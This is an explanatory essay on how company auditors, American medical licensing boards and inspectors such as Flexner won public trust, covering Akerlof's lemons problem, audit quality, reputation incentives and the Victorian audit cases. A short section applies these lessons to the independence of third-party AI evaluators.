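# How auditors, doctors and product testers earned public trust, and what AI auditors can learn

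## Why anyone would trust a checker they cannot check

Company auditors, medical licensing boards and product-testing laboratories all examine something on behalf of people who cannot examine it themselves. An auditor goes through a company's books for investors who will never see them, and a laboratory tests a lamp or a fuse before a buyer plugs it in. Since the 1840s, bodies like these have had to persuade strangers to trust their judgment, and several won that trust and later lost it. Outside organizations that test AI models now have to earn the same kind of trust.

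People who need something checked can rarely judge how well the checker did the job. An investor who could tell a careful audit from a careless one, for example, would have little need for the audit.

### Hidden quality

The standard account of the problem is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers do not. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, both must sell at the same price. That price is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them, and the cars on sale are worse than the cars on the road. Buyers expect this and offer less, so more owners of decent cars decide not to sell.

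Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop trade entirely. In dollar terms, suppose the cars in a town are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only people who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who would be paying $1,000. Cutting the price does not help, because at any price p the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and only 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The market fails because sellers know more than buyers about the quality of each car. The trades would go through if both sides knew the quality, or if neither did.

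Akerlof listed some of the defenses people have built against this. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries it. Licenses for doctors and lawyers reduce uncertainty about who is competent. Schools do something similar for employers by grading job applicants, but Akerlof added that the "certifying establishment" must be credible. Grades from an unreliable school do little to help an able student.

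If investors cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, the lemons problem returns, this time in the market for audits. A careful audit costs more to produce, but the careful auditor cannot charge more for it, and a careless one can undercut the price. In one respect the auditor's position is worse than the car seller's. A driver learns fairly soon whether a car is a lemon, whereas a clean report on an honest company looks the same whether the auditor worked for months or barely looked at the books. Economists call such a service a credence good, one whose quality the customer cannot judge even afterwards. *Auditor reputation, client IPOs, and audit firm data breaches* notes that outsiders rely instead on things they can observe, such as the size of the audit firm.

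### Finding a problem and reporting it

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the chance, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both find a fault in a client's accounts and report it. Research on auditing mostly uses this definition. The combined chance is the probability of finding a fault that exists multiplied by the probability of reporting it once found.

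An auditor who finds 80% of serious problems and reports half of those has an audit quality of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Six in ten problems stay hidden from investors, although the auditor missed only two in ten. Better training would do little, because even an auditor who found every problem would reach only 0.5 if half still went unreported. Raising the chance of reporting to 0.9 would bring quality to 0.72. A second auditor who finds half the problems and reports 80% of them also scores 0.4, but needs better training in finding problems.

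Audit quality determines how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose ten companies in a hundred have seriously misstated their accounts, and auditors never raise false alarms. With audit quality of 0.4, auditors catch and report four of the ten, and the other 96 companies receive clean reports, six of them undeserved. A reader of a clean report should then put the risk of misstatement at about 6%, down from 10%. With quality of 0.72, the risk is about 3%. If auditors find every misstatement but report none, it stays at 10%.

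The first probability depends on skill, effort and access to the evidence. The second depends on independence, meaning freedom from influence by the party under examination. Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, which is whether outsiders believe the checker is independent. Investors can observe only the appearance. Independence has always been difficult for company auditors because the client normally chooses and pays them. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, cite a 1978 American commission that considered complete independence practically impossible for that reason. A checker can also lose its independence gradually, without a bribe or any single bad decision, by coming to see matters as its clients do. This drift toward serving those it checks is usually called capture.

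An auditor may do everything the job requires and still dismay investors who thought the job was larger. This disappointment has nothing to do with either probability. It comes from the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks a check guarantees and what the checker undertakes to do. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill passed on some joke answers to the title question. The shareholder's good auditor is fast and cheap and never misses a fraud, while the professional's comments only where required to. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite work that found a similar difference. Individual investors judge an audit by the auditor's competence, while audit professionals judge it by compliance with auditing standards.

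### When reputation keeps a checker honest

DeAngelo (1981) also argues that large audit firms have their own reason to report what they find. Firms competing for a new client bid below cost for the first year and earn the money back later, once they know the client's books and can work more cheaply. The firm loses those later profits if the client leaves, so every client has some hold over its auditor. But a large firm has many other clients, who may also leave if they learn that it hides problems. According to Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, DeAngelo calls the profits at stake across all the clients a "collateral bond" against cheating.

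A simplified version of the argument yields a threshold. A firm has n clients, each worth the same future profit v, and has found a problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client, and so loses v. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability p that the concealment comes out, in which case every client leaves and the firm loses nv. The expected loss from keeping quiet is p × n × v, and concealment pays when

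p × n × v < v, which is to say when p < 1/n.

A firm with 100 clients gains by concealing only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. With five clients, it gains if the chance is below 20%, and with one client, it gains unless exposure is certain.

The threshold depends heavily on several assumptions. One is that an honest report always loses the firm its client. If that happens only half the time, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Another is that exposure drives away every client. If only ten of the 100 leave, the threshold rises to 10%. The formula also leaves out fines, lawsuits, the loss of a license and conscience, all of which would lower the threshold. Finally, it treats all clients as equally profitable. When they are not, the client's share of the firm's profits replaces 1/n, so the threshold is highest for the largest client.

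The formula also assumes that the firm decides as a single body. Reynolds and Francis studied 1996 accounts audited by the Big Five, the accounting firms that then dominated the audit of large American companies. Each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationwide. But local offices sign the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the sales its office audited. Partners who thought only of their own office would be tempted to accept a risk of exposure about forty times higher than the firm as a whole would.

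Reynolds and Francis then tested whether offices had been lenient with their most important clients. Auditors had warned that 224 of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow might not survive another year. Clients that made up a larger share of their office's business were more likely to receive this warning, and auditors also allowed them less room to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors had worried more about the firm's reputation than about losing the fee. This is decent evidence against the view that auditors always favor whoever pays most, but it comes from a single year and depends on the assumption that auditors treated their smaller clients objectively. It also predates the collapse of Enron in 2001, which brought down one of the five firms.

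Nobody knows how large p is in practice, because concealments that never come out leave no record. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreporting, or 17%. This is only the chance of a charge once the regulator has a case, so estimating p means multiplying it by the chance that the case comes to light. If the 17% is taken at face value, a firm with 100 clients would be deterred if at least about 6% of the misstatements it concealed came to light, since 0.06 × 0.17 is about 1%. This estimate is rough at best, because some of the 533 auditors had presumably concealed nothing, and a firm need not lose all its clients when it is charged.

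Simunic and Stein had a more basic doubt, which was that nobody had shown that auditors get cheaper with experience of a client, as DeAngelo's account of the profits assumes. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. The formula seems to support this second objection, because its threshold concerns a firm that already knows about the problem. A firm that never looked hard has nothing to conceal, and reputation disciplines it only if clients punish carelessness as severely as dishonesty.

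### Past dealings, shared background and formal institutions

Reputation among clients is one of several sources of trust. The sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three in 1986, and *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, still uses the division. Process-based trust comes from past dealings. Characteristics-based trust comes from who the other party is, especially a shared background such as family or community. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements, such as a license or a professional qualification, that apply whoever the parties are.

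Akerlof's examples illustrate all of these. A shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay and hesitated to give it to others. In India, where outside investors risked losing their money to cheats, finance often stayed within a community whose ties encouraged honest dealing. Neither method is much help to a shareholder in a railway five hundred miles away, who has no past dealings with its directors and may have nothing in common with them. That shareholder can rely only on licenses and qualifications.

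People seem to build such institutions when they need them. In *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data*, Zucker and Darby studied collaborations in space science and geophysics. They found that greater demand for trust led collaborators to build more new institutions, while those who already had more to draw on built fewer. But as Mollering (2005) points out, people then have to trust the institutions they rely on. A patient who relies on a medical license, for example, is also relying on the board that issued it.

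### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Any checker added above the first would also need checking. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, edited from lectures for the BBC, argued that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. People need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, so the practical aim is to decide well whom to trust.

Being trusted is different from being trustworthy, which means deserving trust through honesty, competence and reliability. Either can occur without the other. O'Neill's 2009 lecture gives two examples: professional investors entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff before his fraud came out, and many parents refused the measles vaccine although it was safer than the disease. Polls measure only trust. In a 2007 British survey, 90% of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but this is not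 evidence of how truthful either group was. DeAngelo's definition has the same limitation, since it concerns quality as the market assesses it.

O'Neill thinks behavior is better evidence of trust than polls are, but only where people have a choice. Someone who distrusts tap water can buy bottled water, so drinking tap water is some evidence of trust. Where the law requires every listed company to have an audit, investors' use of audited accounts is weak evidence that they trust auditors.

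O'Neill asked whether a system of accountability makes the people under scrutiny behave better, and whether it gives outsiders evidence they can use in deciding whom to trust. A system may do only the first. Long consent forms that patients cannot follow, for example, may keep doctors within the rules without giving patients any better reason to rely on them. Publishing more information does not necessarily help. In her 2002 lectures, O'Neill called deception, rather than secrecy, the enemy of trust, and noted that large amounts of information that nobody can assess may leave people more suspicious.

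### The position of AI evaluators

This applies to third-party evaluators, the organizations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. They include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio and commercial firms such as Accenture, and they work largely by agreement with the companies they assess. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more information cannot replace these evaluators, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The public therefore has to rely on evaluators whose evidence it cannot see. Evaluators' incentives are also less favorable than those of a large audit firm. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so n is small. For an evaluator with four equally important clients, the threshold under the simple formula is 25%. An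 evaluator may also stand to lose access instead of a fee. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that hoping to be invited to the next evaluation can influence the present one, and that the evaluators' own conflict-of-interest rules cannot prevent this.

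## Company auditors in Victorian Britain, 1844 to 1900

Most of the first auditors of British companies were shareholders with no training in accounts. Before 1844, founding a corporation required a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament, both expensive. Many businesses traded instead as large partnerships with transferable shares, and complaints of fraud multiplied. A parliamentary committee under William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, investigated the complaints. Its report led to the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844, which let promoters create a company by registering it but required the company to have an annual audit.

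*Development of the statutory financial audit* sets out the procedure section by section, and it was close to the modern one. Directors drew up a "full and fair" balance sheet and gave it to the auditors at least 28 days before the shareholders' meeting. The auditors had 14 days to confirm it or report specially on it. Ten days before the meeting, the directors sent every shareholder the balance sheet and the auditors' report, and copies also went to a public registry. Shareholders chose at least one auditor, and if they didn't, the Board of Trade appointed one.

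The Act did not ensure that auditors were competent or independent. The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act 1845*, a set of standard clauses for railways and other companies that Parliament created individually, normally required each auditor to own at least one share. A shareholder had a financial reason to check the accounts carefully, but might not know how to read them. In 1849 the accountant William Quilter told a House of Lords committee that a man with no money in a business could act more independently.

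That committee was examining railway audits, after the boom of the 1840s ended in revelations of false accounts. Edwards and West (2021), in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*, quote several of its witnesses. One complained that although shareholders formally elected the auditors, directors had so much influence over the voting that they generally chose them. Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, preferred no audit to one that depended on the directors, which he called "delusive". The committee recommended a government audit. Railway directors defeated the plan, and some proposed instead that the shareholders' auditors hire a professional accountant.

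### Optional audits after 1856

Parliament stopped requiring company audits in 1856. Robert Lowe, who introduced the new companies bill, wanted no obstacle to forming limited companies, whose shareholders can lose only what they invest. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, lists the audit rules in a table of model regulations, which governed any company that had not written its own.

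The model rules were better than the compulsory ones they replaced. Auditors did not have to be shareholders, and they could hire accountants at the company's expense. Officers of the company could not serve as auditors, nor could anyone with a personal interest in its dealings beyond owning shares. Auditors now reported to the shareholders instead of the directors, and had to state whether the balance sheet gave a "true and correct view" of the company's affairs. But founders could reject any or all of the model rules, a freedom that *Contractual Freedom and the Evolution of Corporate Control in Britain* (Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux, 2014) describes as extraordinary.

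For most companies, an audit was optional until 1900. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, argue that companies bought audits anyway because owners and managers both gained. Maltby and Chandler summarize the reasoning in *Auditing*. Owners want an audit because it confirms what the managers tell them, and managers want one because it confirms that they are trustworthy. Auditors protect their reputation for independence because their opinion is worth little without it. If this is right, no law is needed, because the market will supply independent auditors at a fair price.

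Figures from 1886 seem to support the argument. Edwards and West report that, of the 943 companies listed on British stock exchanges whose auditors are known, 725 (77%) used professionally qualified accountants, although no law required them to. Edwards, Anderson and Matthews (1997), in *Accountability in a Free‐Market Economy*, thought that professionals might have become dominant even earlier. However, the 77% covers only companies with known auditors, so it does not show how many companies had no audit. Listed companies also had more reason than most to reassure strangers.

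### Whom the auditors served

Edwards and West doubt that shareholders were the real customers for audits. They found 69 companies that bought a "continuous audit", in which an accountant checked the books during the year instead of only at the end. A large railway might pay £300 a year for this, when the average annual wage was under £50. Most of the work went into catching mistakes and dishonesty by clerks and other employees. Some auditors addressed their reports to the directors, and some also advised them on costs and bookkeeping. Pilkington Brothers, the glassmakers, bought a continuous audit in the 1880s although the business was a partnership and had no outside shareholders to reassure.

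Directors sometimes cooperated less when an audit might expose their own conduct. The directors of the Great Ship Company agreed to a continuous audit in the 1850s and then refused to let the accountants see the books.

The cotton mills of Oldham, in Lancashire, are also hard to reconcile with the market explanation. Maltby and Chandler describe research on mills where each shareholder had one vote, however many shares he owned. These shareholders took a close interest in the business, discussed detailed accounts every quarter and used amateur auditors. Professionals replaced the amateurs only after groups of financiers had bought out the local owners and changed the rule to one vote per share. The new owners could watch the bank balances and authorize spending themselves, and they relied little on published or audited accounts. In these mills, at least, it was not demand from small shareholders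 that brought in professional auditors.

This evidence weakens the inference from the 1886 figures, though it does not prove that professional auditors approved false accounts. Directors evidently thought professional auditors were worth paying for, partly because auditors helped them control their staff, but shareholders who were worried about the directors needed a different service.

### The City of Glasgow Bank

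In June 1878 the directors of the City of Glasgow Bank reported deposits of £8 million and a dividend of 12%, according to the University of Glasgow. The published balance sheet showed assets exceeding liabilities by about £1.5 million. By September, rumors had made investors unwilling to lend to the bank, so it asked other Scottish banks for help. They insisted on an independent examination of its books and refused after seeing the results. The bank closed at the start of October. Accountants then revalued its assets and debts and found a shortfall of £5.2 million, which meant the June accounts had overstated the bank's net worth by about £6.7 million.

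*Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, by Button, Knott and colleagues, explains how the managers hid the losses. They understated what the bank owed and overstated the value of its loans and investments. Four borrowers owed close to £6 million, three quarters of all the bank's lending, and the property they had pledged as security was worth £4.3 million less than that. Nobody at the bank had tried to value this property, and the ledger listed it at figures that seemed to have come from the borrowers. One of the four, James Nicol Fleming, had been a director of the bank until 1876.

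The bank's 1,819 shareholders had unlimited liability, so they had to make up the shortfall out of their own property. In November 1878 the liquidators demanded £500 per share, more than four times what a teacher earned in a year. Only a third of the shareholders could pay in full. In April 1879 the liquidators demanded another £2,250 per share, and the same third covered almost three quarters of the total. Depositors lost nothing. The manager and one director went to prison for 18 months, and five other directors for eight months.

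Other banks responded by voluntarily hiring outside auditors to reassure their shareholders, and the Companies Act 1879 then made outside audits compulsory for banks. The Act also let banks cap what their shareholders would owe in a collapse. In Button and colleagues' samples, the number of banks with unlimited liability fell from 89 in 1869 to two in 1889. Depositors, who had been able to count on shareholders' private fortunes, now had more reason to care whether the accounts were true. Some reformers wanted insiders, who had access to information and power over decisions, to bear heavier liability than ordinary shareholders. *The case for tiered liability* traces how these proposals failed.

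Rival bankers were the first to uncover the fraud. They could withhold their money until they had seen the books, but shareholders scattered across Scotland had no such leverage over the directors.

### What a chartered accountant's title was worth

Accountants had meanwhile begun to organize. Those in Edinburgh obtained a royal charter in 1854, and five existing bodies merged in 1880 to form the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (Sidani, El Masri and Ghanem, *Auditing Reimagined*, 2025). The charters gave members the title of chartered accountant but no monopoly over company audits. An investor who knew nothing else about an auditor could now at least look for the title.

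New entrants served articles, a form of apprenticeship in a member's office, and sat examinations. Both could make an auditor better at finding problems. The power to expel members mattered more to whether he would report them, because an expelled member would lose a title that was valuable with every client. The threat worked only if other members heard about misconduct and were willing to punish a fellow member.

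Keeping rivals out of the profession did not make its members more skilled. It protected investors only if the excluded accountants were worse, but it could raise members' fees either way. Apprenticeships trained recruits but also limited entry to people who could find a place in a member's office. *A Profession at a Crossroads* (Sangster, 2026) describes how the newly organized chartered accountants displaced bookkeepers, who had no organization.

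In England, at least, the new training cannot explain much of the profession's early success. Qualified accountants already dominated the audits of listed companies by 1886, when somebody who had begun an apprenticeship in 1880 could hardly have been in charge of one. Many of the first English members were established practitioners. George Beech, for example, became auditor of the Birmingham Wagon Company in 1868, twelve years before he helped found the English institute. At first the title identified people who already had a reputation, and the institute's training could raise standards only later. The leading firms kept their position for a long time. Maltby and Chandler note that four of the five largest audit firms of 1995 had predecessors among the top ten in 1891.

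Accountants also worked on their image. Quilter told a meeting of London accountants in 1871 that knowledge was not enough and that they needed "fearless independence". Early leaders of the profession treated restrictions on advertising as essential to the image of a professional gentleman. These restrictions raised accountants' status and reduced competition, but did not make them better auditors. Edwards and West regard much of the talk of independence as rhetoric that concealed how closely auditors worked with directors. One of their examples is Edwin Waterhouse, president of the English institute from 1892 to 1894, who had taken over the audit of the London & North Western Railway in 1867. In August 1894, the day before the railway's half-yearly meeting, Waterhouse entertained 13 of its directors at his country house. He may have been honest about their accounts, but a shareholder who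 heard about the party would have had reason to question whether he was.

### Watchdogs and bloodhounds

Accountants disagreed about what an audit involved. Some thought they only had to compare the balance sheet with the books, while others thought they should trace every transaction to its source. In his 1892 textbook, Lawrence Dicksee blamed the disagreement partly on a lack of court rulings (cited in Chandler, 1996, *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*). He put the detection of fraud first among the aims of an audit. By 1896 the Court of Appeal had decided two cases that seemed to settle the disagreement.

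The auditor of the London and General Bank warned its directors about doubtful loans, but he told the shareholders, for whom he worked, only that the value of the assets depended on what they would fetch. The bank then paid a dividend out of its capital, and in 1895 the court held him liable for it. The ruling gave legal force to the second of the two steps in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, reporting a problem after finding it.

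In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the auditors had failed to discover that the mill's manager had inflated the value of its stock. They took the figure from him without checking it. According to an 1896 newspaper report of the judgment in Papers Past, the balance sheet gave the figure "as per manager's certificate". Entries elsewhere in the books would have exposed the fraud if anyone had compared them. After the company failed, the official receiver took the auditors to court.

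The judges cleared the auditors. Lord Justice Lindley held that auditors were not insurers and did not have to take stock themselves, but could rely on a competent and trusted manager unless something aroused suspicion. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor who came across something suspicious had to "probe it to the bottom", but did not have to begin by assuming dishonesty. *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* (Chandler, 1998) found that Lopes was adapting a phrase already in common use.

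Auditing would hardly have been possible as a business without some limit of this kind. Suppose an auditor earned £300 a year from a company and had to make good any fraud he missed. If the possible fraud was £100,000, a 0.3% chance of missing it each year would use up his entire fee, leaving nothing for his time or his clerks. The City of Glasgow Bank had hidden losses 67 times as large. An accountant could provide reasonable care for £300, but not a guarantee. The judges measured reasonable care by what a reasonably competent and careful auditor would do, so the profession's ordinary practice influenced the standard that courts applied to it.

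The limit hurt shareholders. Auditors had least reason to suspect a respected manager, who was also well placed to falsify the stock figure. A careful reader of the words "as per manager's certificate" would have realized that the auditors had not counted the cotton. Many readers would have seen an audited balance sheet and assumed that they had, particularly when the leading textbook put fraud detection first. Sidani and colleagues credit the Kingston ruling with bringing the profession some stability and confidence, but add that it did not close the expectation gap.

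### Compulsory audits by unqualified auditors

The Companies Act 1900 made an annual audit compulsory again for most companies. It barred directors and officers from acting as auditors but did not require any training. A government committee considered professional qualifications in 1918 and recommended no change, saying it had "not traced any mischief which requires remedy". Parliament did not generally restrict the work to people with recognized qualifications or special experience until 1947. By then, most companies had long used qualified accountants by choice.

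Parliament first required company audits in 1844, but investors had little reason to trust the audits that resulted. Professional auditors became established later, while companies were largely free to do without them. They dominated the audits of listed companies at least 14 years before Parliament made audits compulsory again, and 61 years before it required auditors to be qualified. These later laws mostly confirmed what large companies were already doing.

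The market did not do this alone. Railway directors turned to accountants in 1849 partly to avoid a government audit, and Parliament passed the 1879 Act within a year of a notorious fraud. The evidence of what directors thought of auditors is also much better than the evidence of what the public thought. By O'Neill's test, behavior is evidence of trust only where people have a choice, so the optional audits of 1886 are better evidence of trust than the compulsory ones after 1900. But directors usually chose the auditor, and few ordinary shareholders recorded whether they believed the reports.

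## Medical licensing in the United States, 1847 to the 1930s

Voluntary efforts to raise standards in American medicine achieved little until states began to require licenses in the 1870s, whereas British companies hired professional auditors long before Parliament required them to.

Licensing had failed once before. New York passed a licensing law in the 1760s, but nobody enforced it, according to LSU Law's *State Regulation of Medical Practice*. Between about 1830 and 1850, when many voters distrusted privileged institutions, legislatures repealed most of the remaining licensing laws. Mainstream or "regular" doctors had a weak case for keeping them. They often harmed patients by bleeding and purging them, and they competed with homeopaths, who gave tiny doses of drugs, and Eclectics, who preferred herbal remedies. A patient in 1840 may well have been safer with a homeopath than with a regular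 doctor. In 1870 no state licensed physicians, according to *Licensing American Physicians* (Sandvick, 2014).

Doctors founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847. It could recommend better medical education but could not make schools provide it. Most schools were small businesses with no common curriculum, according to *Comprehensive history of 3-year and accelerated US medical school programs*. Johnson (1888), in *The Influence of the Work of the Illinois Medical-Practice Act*, complained that students went wherever a degree took the least study and money, so a school that demanded more risked losing students. Some people practiced without studying at all, using diplomas they had bought, forged or borrowed. Akerlof's warning about unreliable schools applied here, because patients could learn little about a doctor from a diploma.

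### How Illinois judged doctors and their schools

The Illinois Medical Practice Act of 1877, which *Medical News and Items* printed in full that August, required most people practicing medicine in the state to hold a certificate from a seven-member board appointed by the governor. Graduates sent in their diplomas with a sworn statement that they were the people named. The board charged $1 if the diploma was genuine and $20 if it was fraudulent or belonged to somebody else. People without a diploma took an examination, and those who had already practiced in Illinois for ten years were exempt. County clerks kept a register of certificates that anyone could inspect. Practicing without a certificate could bring a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in jail, or both.

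A diploma counted only if it came from a school "in good standing". The Act did not define this phrase, so the board did, and the courts upheld its power to do so. Johnson describes how the board used that power. It began by refusing to recognize any college that graduated two classes in a year, from July 1878. In 1880 it set up a committee to ask colleges whom they admitted, what they taught, how long their terms lasted and what share of students graduated. It then drew up minimum requirements, which took effect in 1884. Colleges had to

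- admit only students with a high school diploma or an equivalent education;
- teach ten subjects, from anatomy to medical jurisprudence;
- require two courses of lectures, in different years, of at least 20 weeks each;
- require dissection and attendance at a hospital;
- graduate nobody with less than three years of study, including time spent with a practicing doctor.

Graduates of a college that fell short had to take the board's examination as if they had no diploma.

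The Illinois State Board of Health had no authority over colleges in other states, but it could make their diplomas less valuable. In 1883 it agreed to recognize diplomas from colleges in Indianapolis and Joplin, Missouri, after both promised to meet its requirements, according to the minutes in *Illinois State Board of Health*. It also published the standing of every medical college in the United States and Canada by name. An 1887 editorial, *The Illinois State Board of Health*, called this work the best of its kind in the country.

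Johnson's figures suggest that colleges responded. Between 1883 and 1888, the number that required some evidence of earlier education rose from 45 to 114. The number teaching hygiene rose from 42 to 114, and the number requiring three courses of lectures from 22 to 43. The figures don't measure how well the colleges taught, and Johnson acknowledged that other states had also passed similar laws by then. Some colleges evaded the pressure by advertising that students who planned to settle in Illinois could make up the missing subjects, while everyone else graduated as before.

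The board depended heavily on its judgment of schools. *Report of the Proceedings of the Illinois State Board of Health* records that the board issued 103 certificates to physicians in one quarter of 1887. Of these, 84 went to graduates of recognized colleges, 14 to people with ten years' practice, and only one to somebody who had passed the examination, while four replaced lost documents. The examination had a poor reputation at first. In 1880 a doctor complained in *Examinations of the Illinois State Board of Health* that weak students who had not finished college were passing it, and the journal's editors agreed that the standard was too low. Under the Act, the board refunded the $5 fee to candidates who failed, so it earned money only from those it passed. This probably mattered little, because the state paid the board's expenses and most members received no salary.

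Regular doctors disliked the board's membership, which included a homeopath, an Eclectic and two laymen. Johnson came to think this mixture was a main reason for the board's success. It made the board harder to dismiss as a weapon of one medical sect. Sandvick found that regular doctors first promoted licensing to push their rivals aside, and only later joined with educated homeopaths and Eclectics to lobby for it. *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915* describes how boards of organized doctors, both regular and irregular, prosecuted practitioners who belonged to neither group, including midwives.

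The Illinois board estimated that within a year the law had driven at least 1,400 people without degrees out of the state, a figure that *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) repeats. Many of those people moved to neighboring states, which Johnson says then passed similar laws in self-defense.

### Dent v. West Virginia

West Virginia's 1881 law was the first genuinely restrictive state licensing law to take effect, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. It exempted doctors who had practiced in the state for ten years, but Frank Dent had practiced there, with his father, for only six. The state board rejected his diploma from an Eclectic college because it did not consider the college reputable. Dent kept practicing, and a court convicted him.

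In January 1889 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so patients must rely on a license from an authority that can. Akerlof described this problem of hidden quality 81 years later. A state could therefore stop a man from continuing his occupation, provided its requirements were relevant to the work and people could meet them with reasonable study. The decision also protected the method Illinois had developed, since the case arose from a board's low opinion of a school. By 1900 almost every state and territory licensed doctors.

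### Flexner's inspections

Boards could now reject bad schools but needed a way to identify them. The AMA's education council approved 82 of the 160 schools it surveyed in the 1900s, according to *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, a study of the founder of osteopathy. The AMA then turned to the Carnegie Foundation, an educational charity. The foundation hired Abraham Flexner, a schoolteacher with no medical degree, to inspect all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada.

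The foundation paid for the work, so Flexner did not depend on the schools for his fee. In the introduction to Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), the foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, wrote that Flexner visited each school and checked every detail against information from the AMA's own visits and, for member schools, the records of the Association of American Medical Colleges. Pritchett's claim that at least two independent observers supported each fact was somewhat generous. *Lessons learned*, a history of veterinary education, notes that the foundation appointed Flexner to work with Nathan Colwell, the secretary of the AMA's council. The AMA's records were therefore not a fully independent check on Flexner's, and the AMA's members stood to gain if there were fewer new doctors.

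Flexner described the schools by name, state by state. A table at the back listed each school's number of teachers, enrollment, fee income and budget. Some schools had questioned whether an outside body had the right to publish such facts. Pritchett answered that colleges served the public, even when privately owned, and that the public was entitled to know how they were run.

Few readers could judge a lecture on pathology, but anyone could understand that a school had no money for a laboratory. Nearly half the schools had incomes below $10,000 a year. Pritchett expected weak schools to reply that devoted teachers mattered more than money, and thought this noble sentiment hid a great deal of sham. He had a point, although the figures measured what schools spent, not how their graduates treated patients. He also complained that America had four or five times as many doctors per person as Germany,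 and called for fewer schools and fewer, better-trained graduates.

Closures followed quickly. *Our Contemporaries* (1914), a column in a medical journal, counted 106 schools in the United States and nine in Canada in August 1913, a total of 115, which was about a quarter fewer than Flexner had inspected. By 1935, more than half of American schools had merged or closed, according to PAHx's *Flexner Report*.

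The number of American medical schools was already falling before Flexner's report. The AMA had counted 160, and Flexner's 155 included Canadian schools. Pritchett noted that medical schools had been profitable until recently because lectures were cheap, and that laboratories had since made good teaching much more expensive. States were also demanding longer degrees. Many weak schools would probably have closed anyway, and nobody can say how many closed because of Flexner. But his report made it more embarrassing for a university to keep a bad medical school, and gave licensing boards a public record to cite.

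### Why states licensed doctors

Economists have offered two competing explanations for licensing. One, which Hayne Leland developed in 1979, is that it protected patients from a lemons problem. Akerlof's used cars illustrate the argument. The cars' values to their owners were spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, buyers valued each car 50% more than its owner did, and none sold. Suppose that inspectors ban the worst 35% of cars, those worth less than $700 to their owners. At a price of $2,000, the owners of the other 65% will all sell. These cars are worth an average of $1,350 to their owners and $2,025 to buyers, so buyers will pay that price and all of them can be sold.

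In the same example, if the inspectors set the minimum at $1,900, trade also resumes, but in only 5% of the cars. Leland thought a profession that set its own minimum was more likely to set it too high than too low.

Milton Friedman and Reuben Kessel argued instead that the profession used licensing to restrict the supply of doctors and raise their incomes. Friedman and Simon Kuznets had found in 1945 that doctors earned more than dentists, even after allowing for doctors' longer training, and attributed the difference to licensing laws that the AMA had lobbied for.

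Law and Kim (2004) point out in *Specialization and Regulation* that both explanations predict licensing will reduce entry, raise incomes and have the profession's support. They differ on quality, which should improve if licensing protects patients, and stay the same or get worse if it only limits competition. Law and Kim compared American states between 1880 and 1930. More urban states tended to license doctors sooner, which fits the view that licensing protects patients, because people in cities were less likely to know a doctor's local reputation. States with more doctors per person also acted sooner, which fits either explanation. Requirements for a four-year medical degree and two years of college beforehand reduced the number of doctors.

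States with stricter licensing had fewer deaths among infants and mothers, and fewer from appendicitis, which surgeons could by then treat. Cancer deaths, which doctors could do little about, did not differ. One would expect this pattern if licensing improved doctors' skills. However, diabetes deaths did not differ either, although insulin had been available since 1922. Anderson and colleagues note that the result for mothers is based on only two years of data.

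Using the same income data as Friedman and Kuznets, Law and Kim also found that doctors in stricter states earned no more than doctors elsewhere between 1929 and 1932. This finding does not refute the earlier study, because by 1929 states differed in only three of the requirements, and a national shortage that raised doctors' incomes everywhere would not appear in a comparison between states. Law and Kim found that stricter licensing led to more appeals in malpractice cases, and they suggest that clearer standards made it easier for patients to sue. If so, licensing helped patients hold licensed doctors to account.

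In a 1982 history of American medicine, the sociologist Paul Starr put more weight on doctors' "cultural authority". On this view, people came to defer to doctors as science gave doctors better diagnoses and some treatments that worked, and this confidence made it easier for the profession to win legal powers. The timing only partly fits this view. Surgery did improve greatly, but states began licensing doctors in the 1870s, when doctors could still cure few diseases.

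### Midwives and maternal deaths

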